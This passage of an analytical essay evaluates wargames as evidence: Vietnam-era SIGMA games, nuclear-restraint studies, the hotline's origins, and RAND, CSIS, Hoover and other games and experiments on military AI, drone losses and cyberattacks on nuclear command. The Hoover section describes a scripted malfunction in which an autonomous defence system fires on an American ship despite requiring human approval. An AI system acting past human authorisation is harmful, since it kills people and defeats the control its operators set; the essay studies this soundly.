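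Schneider and Ganz say that the games also reduced McCone's confidence in strategic bombing, but Ford's evidence suggests that he doubted gradual bombing more than bombing itself. In April 1965 McCone warned that the planned attacks on the North were too modest to force a decision in Hanoi, and a former assistant of his confirmed to Ford that McCone had wanted any bombing to be sudden and on a large scale.

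It is unclear how much the president knew. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the games' results went beyond McNamara. Robert Johnson said in 1985 that he had been assured his group's written study was read at the highest levels, probably including the president. The two accounts are compatible because Johnson was describing the study, not the games.

Officials who did read these warnings had a reason to go ahead that depended little on whether they believed them. According to Johnson, the Los Angeles Times reports, they felt they had no alternative because they expected a negotiated settlement to lead to an early communist takeover. Johnson's committee couldn't suggest another strategy that would have prevented one. A president can't learn from a test of one failed option whether the others are better, so Ball's four-way comparison was closer to what he needed.

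### How the war compared

The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965 and gradually increased it. The war matched only some parts of SIGMA II.

| | In the game | In the war |
|---|---|---|
| American Marines | Ordered to Vietnam on 26 February 1965 | Landed at Da Nang on 8 March 1965 |
| North's response to bombing | Kept sending troops south | Kept sending troops south |
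| Haiphong harbour | Mined in the first weeks of play | Mined in 1972 |
| Mobilisation | Partial mobilisation in the first move | President Johnson declined to call up the reserves in 1965 |
| War beyond South Vietnam | Blue planned landings in the North | American ground forces never invaded the North |
| China | Blue planned air strikes on Chinese targets | The United States never launched a bombing campaign against China |

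The most famous match between the games and later events is the Marines' landing at Da Nang. The Hoover Institution claims that the games accurately predicted the dates of the landing and of the bombing campaign. The landing date was only ten days off. But play started on 12 April in game time, so the order sending in the Marines, dated 26 February, was part of the scenario the organisers had written. At least one account credits the order to the officer playing the president, which doesn't fit that chronology. Blue's opening moves in April also closely followed existing contingency plans. The organisers and players knew what the Pentagon was considering, so it's not very surprising that the Pentagon later did some of it.

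The games' prediction of the North's response is more impressive, because it was a judgement about an opponent on which informed people disagreed. On 9 October 1964, after both games, a formal American intelligence estimate predicted that gradually increasing air attacks would probably make the North suspend its military attacks in the South for a time. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and expected more attacks. The North did increase its attacks, as the bureau and the games had predicted.

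Schneider and Ganz add that the SIGMA games kept reaching similar conclusions over several years, despite changes in scenario, rules and players. In 1962, two years before the Gulf of Tonkin, a Red team said it meant to win even if this took years, while Blue seemed to be trying not to lose. The organisers concluded that American troops would stay for some time once they arrived. These repeated results are better evidence than a single game would be, although the games from 1966 onwards could draw on events already under way in Vietnam.

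Even so, the match doesn't show that games forecast well. Johnson's group had reached the same answer through ordinary analysis before SIGMA I began, and many of the game's participants were intelligence officers. If the people playing Hanoi already expect it to hold out, they will probably play it that way, and the game will mostly repeat what they believe. To credit the game with the forecast, one would have to show that it was more accurate than the same people's written predictions.

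Selection bias is also a problem. The Pentagon ran four or five political-military games a year in the 1960s, and people still write about SIGMA largely because it came true. If 40 independent games in a decade each had a 5 per cent chance of resembling later events by luck, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 87 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and luck is a less plausible explanation for several SIGMA games that agree. But judging the method's accuracy would require a list of all the games, with a record of what each one implied written down before the events, and not just its best-known success.

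The players in SIGMA II got the direction of the war right but overestimated how fast and how far it would spread. An official who trusted everything in the game would have prepared for a clash with China by the summer of 1965. Compressing months of crisis into three afternoons may encourage this error, because each session needs a new decision and waiting is dull for the players. A government would have learned something useful by using such a game to decide whether bombing would work, but it could have gone badly wrong if it had also used the game to decide how many troops to keep ready for a war with China.

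### Nuclear restraint in the archives

Blue never used a nuclear weapon in SIGMA II, partly because the control team ruled it out. The game is therefore poor evidence of what the players would have done if left alone. This is a problem for anyone who studies old games to learn how leaders think about nuclear war.

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of Cold War games in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war. The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* explains the reason for the research. Other scholars had cast doubt on whether the American public holds a norm against using nuclear weapons, meaning a shared belief that using them would be wrong. But the public doesn't decide whether to launch them, so Pauly looked at whether elites were willing to use them in different scenarios and how they explained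 their choices.

His central finding is that participants decided against nuclear attacks, partly because they feared nuclear retaliation. They also worried about their reputations, and some thought conventional weapons would work better.

These reasons would hold in different circumstances. Fear of retaliation should weaken if the enemy has no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them. A preference for conventional weapons should weaken if the conventional war is going badly, as it was for Blue when its members began to argue about nuclear strikes on China. Concern for reputation could persist in both cases. This concern also suggests that a norm can restrain someone who doesn't share it, because a president who sees nothing wrong with a nuclear strike may still expect voters and allies to be appalled.

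Real leaders have been restrained too. Ludvik (2019) notes in *Article Review 120* that the historical answer to Pauly's question, whether leaders would use nuclear weapons, has been an almost unqualified no. This match is weak evidence that the games can predict leaders' decisions, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and any method that always predicts restraint would have the same record. Pauly's evidence is more valuable for what it shows about the players' reasons than as a forecast.

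The archive limits what historians can learn from these games. They can study only the games whose records survived and were released, and the organisers wrote the reports. For SIGMA I-64, the catalogue lists a scenario, messages, a game summary and a critique, but no transcript of the discussions. Censors removed most of the names attached to roles in the SIGMA II record. Historians therefore often can't tell whether a cautious argument came from a general or a diplomat, or compare it with what the same person advised in a real crisis.

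The games were also rarely repeated from the same starting point. Suppose players used nuclear weapons in two games out of ten, both of which began with a Soviet invasion of Europe, while the other eight concerned smaller crises. The 20 per cent rate would then reflect the organisers' choice of scenarios as much as the players' attitudes. An experimental game could have isolated the effect of, say, an enemy's ability to retaliate, but Pauly's material came from games that the Pentagon had run for other purposes.

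The outcome of a crisis game may depend heavily on who plays it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes a dispute at RAND in the early 1950s, when its mathematics and social science divisions were both trying to understand what nuclear weapons meant for war and politics. In the games that came out of this work, the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists held back. The difference could come from the players or from the design of the games, but either way, "American strategists" is too broad a category to have one attitude to nuclear use.

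### The hotline story

SIGMA produced the right answer to the main question but apparently changed very little. The US–Soviet hotline is the usual example of a game changing policy. RAND Europe states in its gaming brochure, without giving a source, that the idea for the "famous red telephone" arose from a RAND game in 1961.

The direct link between Washington and Moscow that opened in 1963 used teletype machines, which print messages, rather than telephones. More importantly, the idea is older than the game. In the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*, Steven Miller writes that a direct link had been proposed, without success, as early as 1958. The need became urgent after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, during which the two governments struggled to communicate and the delays made the crisis more dangerous.

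The official record also starts there. Miller traces the hotline agreement to an American working paper of December 1962 on reducing the risk of accidental war. President Kennedy defended the plan in June 1963 as a way to avoid dangerous delays and misreadings in a crisis. Both governments had just learned of these dangers from frightening experience, without needing a game.

Several people have a claim to the idea of keeping communication channels open in wartime. One is Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on crisis games and later disagreed with RAND's Robert Levine about what such games can teach. Schelling gave some credit to *Red Alert*, a popular novel about nuclear war. In a passage that the Stanley Center (2020) quotes, he called the idea an "obvious point", which may explain why others thought of it too.

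A weaker version of RAND Europe's story could still be true. Officials in a 1961 game may have found that they couldn't reach the other side quickly, and one of them may have pushed for a direct link after the Cuban missile crisis. A memo or minutes from those years connecting the game to the December 1962 paper would be good evidence of this. Without such a record, the game is at best one of several places where people had the idea, and the missile crisis explains much better why the two governments finally acted on it.

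## Two games on AI and deterrence, by RAND and CSIS

Cold War archives hold no evidence of how leaders behave when machines do some of the surveillance, targeting and firing. RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, each ran games to study whether AI in armed forces makes a crisis harder to control. RAND's players faced a live opponent, and the crisis got out of control. CSIS put two groups of experts through the same scripted crisis, told only one group what the rival's AI could do, and found few differences in how the groups responded.

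### RAND's game

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, draws on an exploratory game set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All sides had AI and autonomous systems. In the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the team wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions at that speed.

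China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had crews on its ships and submarines, while the United States and Japan kept people in charge of decisions and relied mostly on uncrewed craft. Players could change how much autonomy their machines had, and they used these settings to show resolve.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo published a summary of the moves in December 2020. China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the central AI system that advised China's commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier wasn't modern enough to depend on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy for the exercises,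 which China watched without intervening.

China's AI then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players were bewildered, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies then decided that China had gone too far, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard.

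These were the first deaths in the game, and Wong recalls that they "really raised the temperature". China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew beyond the missiles' range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

The events RAND describes come from a single wargame, which shows one way a machine's decision could lead to war but doesn't show how likely that is.

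RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong says the machines escalated in ways that people didn't expect and couldn't manage. The published sequence of moves gives only limited support to the point about speed. The Americans couldn't tell what the blockade was for, and they would have been just as confused if China had taken a week to plan it. China could sink an uncrewed cargo ship and shoot down uncrewed aircraft without killing anyone, so its players may have thought the risk was low. People then decided to sink the submarine.

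Machine speed is also hard to study in a wargame because the players talk at human speed. Someone has to decide what the machines did in the seconds before anyone could intervene, so any escalation in those seconds depends on that person's assumptions about machines.

RAND's own explanation is based on who makes the decisions and who is physically at risk. RAND considers escalation less likely when people decide and machines do the fighting, because people can stop to think and a lost drone creates less pressure for revenge, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. But the game included only these two of the four possible combinations, the first on the US and Japanese side and the second on China's. Its results therefore can't separate the effects of leaving decisions to AI, putting crews in danger, and China being the side trying to change the region. The safer combination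 also had a drawback, since it left Japan and the United States reacting while China chose when to escalate.

RAND also found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. This is plausible because an attacker knows that deaths will probably bring retaliation, and experiments on drone shoot-downs have tested part of this reasoning more directly. However, RAND also reports that allies may not see replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones as a weaker commitment. Both findings can hold only if allies and enemies judge the replacement differently, and one game is not enough to establish that they do.

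RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate, but it lists this as an implication for deterrence, not something it saw in the game. Burgess Laird, a co-author of the report, develops the argument in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). If a government reduced its attacks to make room for diplomacy, an enemy's autonomous weapons could treat the lull as a chance to attack if they were programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity. Laird also thinks that fear of losing at machine speed would give each side a reason to strike first. Both arguments deserve testing, but the summary of the game doesn't show either effect.

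### The CSIS experiment

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2024) describes games that the think tank's Futures Lab ran in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. All played Green State, which has a treaty with the smaller Orange State. Orange has a maritime dispute with Purple State, and both Green and Purple have nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The organisers invented the countries to reduce the influence of players' views about China or the United States.

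The organisers randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups read the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives, and only the intelligence estimate differed. One group learned what Purple's AI could do and that it roughly matched Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how good it was or how Purple's leaders used it.

Unknown to the players, Purple followed a script and escalated in every round whatever Green did. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, split equally among diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing as many as 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's satellites, early-warning radars, airfields and ports, and threatened to use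 nuclear weapons if Green struck again.

In the last two rounds, players chose a military response and which part of Purple's battle network to target. A battle network connects sensors, communications, data processing, decision-makers and weapons. Players also rated the nuclear risk of their response from 1 (no risk) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians).

| Measure | Rival's AI known | Rival's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
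|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: types of response | Mixed diplomatic, military and other means | The same | No |
| Round 1: strength of response, from 1 to 6 | 10 choices at level 1, 14 at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1, 23 at level 3 | No, on average |
| Rounds 2 and 3: part of the network to target | Mostly decision-making and processing | Mostly weapons | No |
| Round 2: expected retaliation | Limited and conventional | The same | No |
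| Round 3: expected retaliation | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | The same | No |
| Round 3: military response | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional attack | Yes |

The two groups of players differed significantly only at the end. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and talked about sending signals to both Purple's leaders and their algorithms, to leave a way out. Players who didn't know argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or hitting hard enough to make the rival stop. They stayed below the nuclear threshold but used more force to make up for what they didn't know.

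The groups also behaved a little differently in the first round. The group without the information wanted more diplomatic contact, partly to find out how Purple used AI. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors, and both worried that Purple's systems might misread this as preparation for an attack. CSIS says that players who knew about Purple's AI expected it to detect weak signals, so they could rely on them. The group without the information preferred stronger probes at level 3, which made up 60 per cent of its choices, compared with 36 per cent in the informed group.

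A gap that large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time if all the choices were independent. They may not have been, because each player made several choices and the players in a room discussed the crisis together. Comparing six levels also makes it more likely that at least one will show a large gap by chance. The percentages imply about 77 choices in total, but 29 players making three each would have made 87, so this measure seems to leave some out.

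The results that show no difference are also weak evidence, because the sample was small. Suppose each group had 14 or 15 players, and a quarter of one group would choose a certain option. The experiment would have had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if around three quarters of the other group would choose it. If 45 per cent would, the experiment would usually have missed the difference, which could matter a great deal in a nuclear crisis.

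The significant result needs similar caution. Even if there were no real effect, six independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level about 26 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>). One persuasive person in the room could also have moved several votes towards a harder strike. The result is still the most interesting in the study, because the players' discussion gives a believable reason for it, but someone should repeat the game before a government relies on it.

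### What the experiment could not test

CSIS concludes from the first round that AI is not inherently escalatory. The experiment couldn't show this, because both groups faced a rival that had AI and differed in whether they knew about it. To learn whether AI itself causes escalation, the organisers would have needed a third group whose rival had no AI. CSIS proposes nearly the same comparison for future research, along with a group whose rival has more AI than Green.

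CSIS also says it saw no sign of a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another into responding. The game left out the second state's response, because Purple's scripted moves couldn't change in reaction to extra surveillance.

Players in the better-informed group were also optimistic because they expected most warning algorithms to work with probabilities. CSIS adds that wars are rare, so a system trained on past data should treat extra surveillance flights as routine. The rarity of war justifies a low probability, but a low probability may still be enough to trigger an alert. By the rule used earlier for Brenn, an alert at a probability of 2 per cent is worthwhile if the loss would be more than 50 times the alert's cost, and most governments would put the loss from a nuclear attack far higher than that.

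### Whether the two games conflict

RAND's game suggests that AI can cause inadvertent escalation, while CSIS found that it made little difference to crisis management. In RAND's game, machines took actions that players had to respond to, whereas in the CSIS game, players mainly read about AI in an intelligence estimate. Both results could be true if experienced officials stay calm when they hear about a rival's AI but may lose control once it starts directing ships.

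In both games, the trouble may also have come partly from players not understanding how their rival used AI. RAND's American players couldn't understand a move that an AI had chosen, and the CSIS players who knew least about Purple's AI chose the strongest attack. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it rests on one confusing blockade and one significant result out of six.

A better test would combine the two designs. Two live teams would play each game. An AI would make Purple's first ambiguous move in half the games and a human commander would make it in the other half, and Green would know which of them had made it. If Green escalated more after the AI's move, the organisers could attribute the difference to the machine with some confidence. But each game would count as one observation, so detecting the same gap between 25 and 75 per cent would take about 30 games, or 300 people with five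 on each team. This helps explain why researchers so often choose a script.

### Which policies the games support

RAND recommends more work on deterrence theory, more wargames, and an assessment of whether new weapons and ways of using them are likely to cause escalation. The evidence supports these proposals well. A single game is enough to show that a danger is worth checking before an armed force buys a system, and the assessment would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. The game gives much weaker support to any particular rule, such as requiring human approval for every shot, because nobody replayed it with that rule in place.

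CSIS makes the bolder proposal that states discuss arms control for AI, including norms or treaties on attacks against the parts of a battle network that process data and support decisions. The players' discussions lend this idea some support. Players who knew about Purple's AI worried that striking data centres, which often share a site with power and telecommunications equipment, could kill civilians and make Purple escalate. Some in the other group feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with old information and make their advice worse. But CSIS also says that the better-informed group preferred to target processing and decision-making, so it isn't clear that these players would have accepted a ban.

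The third-round result supports a narrower policy of finding out in peacetime how a rival uses AI and telling it something about one's own use. CSIS recommends better intelligence and unofficial exercises between American and Chinese participants. These seem sensible because they cost little compared with the risk. However, the better-informed group knew that the two sides' AI was roughly equal. A country that learned its rival was far ahead might be more frightened than if it didn't know.

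CSIS also tells the national security community to stop worrying about "Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, and to build more tools that help officials handle information. The experiment provides almost no evidence for this advice, because players didn't use such tools to make decisions and no group played without AI in the scenario.

A later tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested a more specific proposal, safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels, which existing rules of the air and sea don't cover well (Breaking Defense, 2024). The expert participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new rules even if China refuses to, or agrees and then breaks them. This advice is useful because it considers more than one Chinese response. The participants judged that the rules would reduce accidents, but a tabletop game can't measure by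 how much.

### Recent games on nuclear decisions

Neither RAND nor CSIS asked players to decide on a nuclear launch with an AI system advising them. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025), published by the European Leadership Network, argues that researchers should use experimental wargames to study such decisions. Rautenbach thinks nuclear states will mostly leave the final decision to humans, so the greater danger is that AI will influence what leaders see and which options they consider. People may trust a machine too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, especially when they have only minutes to decide. Rautenbach suggests varying whether players have AI advice and running a simple game dozens or hundreds of times.

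In an earlier tabletop exercise, by contrast, players had more confidence in advice from people than in advice from machines. The exercise was part of the research for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), which also drew on interviews and panel discussions. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders. The players' preference doesn't refute Rautenbach, since players in a conference room have time to be sceptical and haven't spent years watching the system get things right. Distrust is also dangerous if the machine has correctly identified a false alarm. An experiment could give every group the same warning, attribute it to an officer in some groups and to an AI in others, and vary how long players have to respond.

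The institute held a larger exercise in Washington on 10 April 2025, with more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and people from civil society. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) sets out the four imagined worlds that they discussed. These differ in how far nuclear states have built AI into their command systems and in how well international rules govern its use:

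- AI is common in nuclear command, but strong rules keep people in control and forbid it to recommend targets.
- States race to adopt AI without any shared rules, and it updates target lists in real time.
- States keep AI out of critical functions and use it for tasks such as maintenance.
- The United States and China are cautious, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea adopt AI aggressively.

Participants considered how AI would affect strategic warning, targeting and advice to leaders in each world. Like the Ottawa workshop, the exercise was a facilitated discussion without opposing teams. The scenarios also settle some of the most important questions in advance. In the world without rules, for example, the text states that AI shortens the time for decisions and raises the risk of a pre-emptive strike, so participants could suggest ways to reduce that risk but couldn't test whether AI would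 raise it.

In autumn 2025, the Hoover Institution ran a game in which players did have to decide how much authority to give an AI, though the AI controlled conventional naval defences, not nuclear weapons. The only detailed account is an article by one of the players, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. Congressional-style staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese commanders advising President Xi Jinping during a confrontation over Taiwan. They could turn on a system that would coordinate a whole fleet's defences and had been 95 per cent accurate in tests. A separate Stanford experiment varied the accuracy of such a weapon.

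Every group turned the system on but required a human order before it could fire, and kept that requirement no matter how dangerous the crisis became. The organisers then scripted a malfunction in which the system fired on an American ship anyway, killing several people. Because the malfunction was scripted, the game is not evidence of how often human approval would fail. The players' caution is striking because China's team in RAND's game had left many of its battlefield decisions to AI.

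## Experiments on drone losses and cyberattacks on nuclear command

The crisis in RAND's game became much more dangerous once people died, but too much else was changing for the game to show how much it mattered whether a crew was aboard. Real incidents are hard to interpret for the same reason. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia may have responded more forcefully because the jet had a crew, or because this was the second incident in two months.

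*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) isolated the effect of the crew by giving several teams the same shoot-down and changing only whether the aircraft had a crew on board. A second research programme used a similar approach to study cyberattacks on nuclear command. Neither included AI, so their results apply to AI only if players would still act for the same reasons.

### An aircraft with or without a crew

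Lin-Greenberg ran his games in autumn 2017 at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and at Harvard. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as planners at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to write a response for a senior commander.

In the scenario, the United States is helping an invented ally, Dakastan, in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage lands in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a crewed aeroplane that does similar work, and that all four people aboard had died. Players could propose any response, but they faced no live opponent and the game ended after one move.

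| What the team recommended or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanting to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanting to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Fear of unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |

If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment had a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed group. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but seven teams are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

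The last two rows show that most teams in both groups worried about starting a war and about looking weak, so neither worry explains the difference. The teams that lost a crew also wanted to reduce Katunia's ability to shoot down anyone else, and two of them were angry. "The gloves are off," said an Army colonel. The teams that lost a drone joked about it, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still responded, for example by protesting through diplomats, raising the alert level or planning fighter escorts for later flights.

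The teams that lost a crew also limited their responses. On one team, a cyber operations officer wanted to position forces before using any. His teammates overruled him but chose to hit only one missile site, with an aircraft that would stay over Dakastan.

The games could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of losing its crew, because the people aboard died. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American military officers, which varied whether the pilot was killed, captured or rescued. On average, officers chose a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even if the pilot survived. The aircraft's price seems to matter much less. An MC-12 costs about four times as much as a Predator, but the teams that lost an MC-12 never mentioned the price. When Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million in 2019,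 President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard, and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack.

### Whether cheaper losses invite more incidents

If shooting down a drone carries little risk, governments may do it more often. They may also send drones to places where they wouldn't send a pilot. Lin-Greenberg acknowledged both possibilities in *Game of Drones* (2019), and later showed in another wargame that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone. In his book *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that drone operations are less likely to grow into wider conflicts than similar crewed ones. Schleusener, reviewing the argument, quotes Lin-Greenberg's phrase for the overall result, "more but milder conflicts".

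Drones could lower the risk of war from each shoot-down, but more frequent shoot-downs could cancel out that benefit. Suppose a rivalry produces ten shoot-downs of crewed aircraft in a decade, each with a 2 per cent chance of leading to war. The chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18 per cent. If drones cut the risk per incident to 0.5 per cent but the number of incidents rises to 50, the chance is 1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup>, or about 22 per cent. With these invented numbers, drones make war less likely only if there are fewer than about 40 incidents, four times the original number.

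Nobody has measured that increase well enough to settle the matter. A book note published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, criticizes Lin-Greenberg for never weighing "more frequent" against "less escalatory" to reach a judgment about total violence, even though he suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports. The criticism is fair because an export policy affects both how many incidents occur and how each one ends. The experiment supports the narrower advice that a commander who has already decided to fly a reconnaissance mission near a rival's missiles should probably send a drone if it can do the job.

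The calculation also assumes that earlier losses don't affect how a state responds to the next one, which may understate the risk of escalation from drone losses. Lin-Greenberg expects states to lose patience if losses mount, especially states with small fleets. Something like this happened in RAND's game, where the allies lost a series of uncrewed craft and then sank a crewed submarine. Lin-Greenberg's players faced only one loss each, so his experiment can't show how many they would have tolerated.

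The main result should carry over fairly well to a drone that AI controls, as long as the drone is the one attacked. A Predator has a human pilot on the ground, but the players cared that nobody was on board, and that would still be true if software flew it. Players might react more strongly, though, if a rival could recover a valuable AI model from the wreckage. An officer on a drone team said that the loss of an extremely sensitive aircraft could justify sending special forces or bombing the remains.

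The experiment provides almost no evidence about attacks on people initiated by a drone's software. The government that was attacked would have to decide whether the attack was deliberate, and some of its own people might have been killed.

### A cyber weapon and a weakness in nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a much larger sample of 580 people, who played in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020 at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Argentina. Most players were American, and just over half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Teams of four to six played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally powerful neighbour was stirring up an uprising in a border region. In a second, separate crisis, the neighbour had invaded and was considering the first use of nuclear weapons. Twenty teams played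 only the first crisis.

In one treatment, teams received a cyber weapon against the neighbouring country's nuclear command system. It would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch, though nobody knew for how long. In another, teams learned that the neighbour had the same kind of weapon against them and that they didn't know how to fix the weakness in their own system. A third treatment gave teams both the weapon and the weakness, and a fourth gave them neither. Schneider and colleagues described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical words, so that any difference in how players treated them would come from the players.

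There were reasons to expect escalation from either treatment. A government that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons might fire them while it still can, though the same fear could also make it more cautious. A government with a cyber weapon might become overconfident and try to disarm its rival.

| | Weapon and weakness | Weapon only | Weakness only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crisis: nuclear alert | 38% | 41% | 28% | 28% |
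| Second crisis: number of teams | 26 | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Second crisis: cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command | 92% | 82% | Just over 30% (both groups without the weapon) | Just over 30% (both groups without the weapon) |
| Second crisis: nuclear attack | 11% | 21% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, about eight teams did, judging by the percentages, and all eight had the cyber weapon. If the weapon made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams that had it is about 0.4 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the gap in nuclear alerts in the first crisis, which would arise by chance about one time in five. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is only about five teams against three, which is too small to show that a team with the weapon is more careful when it has a weakness of its own.

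Players mostly used the cyber weapon to stop the neighbour from launching. Many thought it was less escalatory than an air strike because it was covert. But it also encouraged larger plans. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote about counterforce (attacking the neighbour's nuclear forces), and 39 of them included the cyberattack. About half of the 39 combined it with other attacks. One plan was to disable the neighbour's command, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and then retake the lost territory.

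Schneider and colleagues call this overconfidence. Some of the confidence came from the briefing, which told players that the weapon would probably work. Their better evidence is that players trusted the weapon but played down the weakness, even though the descriptions of the two matched. Some teams planned to patch a flaw that the briefing had told them they didn't know how to fix. Nearly a third of the teams without the weapon still planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear command, but the response form in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* offered that attack to every team as one of 16 actions, which may have led some players to assume they could do it.

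The treatment was deliberately extreme. Schneider and colleagues say that such a powerful cyber weapon is unlikely to exist unless a country has centralised its nuclear command and has very few backups. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what current cyber weapons would do.

### Restraint and automated launch

The weakness didn't make players use nuclear weapons first. Among players whose team had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said it had restrained their use of nuclear weapons. One doubted whether "our nuclear deterrence was real". These answers are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem. Teams with neither treatment also never used nuclear weapons, so the weakness couldn't lower the rate further, and players may be wrong about why they acted as they did. The results are still evidence against the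 fear that such a weakness will quickly lead to a first strike.

Some teams responded to the weakness more dangerously, by giving junior commanders launch authority in advance (pre-delegation) or by planning to automate retaliation. One team wanted to emphasise its "dead hand" orders. The name comes from a Soviet system that passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker if its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*).

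Schneider and colleagues say that many teams turned to pre-delegation or automation, but they don't give a percentage. Neither option was on the form, so players had to think of it and write it in. That makes the finding more interesting, but teams that didn't mention either option might still have chosen one if it had been listed. The experiment can't establish how much the weakness increased the demand for automation.

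One team in the first crisis ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this order. In the second crisis, more than four in five teams with the cyber weapon attacked that kind of system, often because they considered it the milder option. Such a cyberattack on the first team could have started the nuclear war that the attackers were trying to prevent. The game had no live opponent, so no team had to play out this form of inadvertent escalation.

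Teams that automated retaliation hoped this would deter the neighbour, and there is some evidence that it could. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia, and varied how Russia threatened NATO countries. All three groups gave some sign of finding a nuclear threat more credible or effective if a machine would carry it out, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely. A government could therefore gain bargaining power from automation while increasing the danger to everyone, including itself.

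### The cost of a loss and confidence in one's forces

Using drones made losses less serious, so players had less reason to retaliate after an attack. Cyber weapons affected the earlier decision of whether to attack, because they changed what players believed their own forces could achieve.

A simple model shows why confidence can be dangerous. Let *s* be the probability that an attempt to disarm a rival succeeds, *G* the gain from success and *R* the damage from retaliation if it fails. The attempt looks worthwhile when *s* × *G* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *R*, or when *s* is above *R* / (*G* + *R*). If retaliation would be 20 times as bad as success would be good, the threshold is about 95 per cent. An overconfident adviser who raised a government's estimate of *s* from 90 to 97 per cent could therefore lead it to attack, even if the weapon had not changed.

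AI could affect stability through either mechanism, and sometimes through both. If a fleet of uncrewed vessels used AI to hunt missile submarines, its owner might stay calm after losing a few because no crews would be at risk. But both the owner and its rival might come to believe that the fleet could find all the rival's submarines. The fleet would look stabilising in light of the drone experiment, but the cyber experiment gives a reason to worry about that confidence. Confidence probably matters more for such a system, because a mistake about a disarming strike would do far more harm than a clash over a lost vessel.

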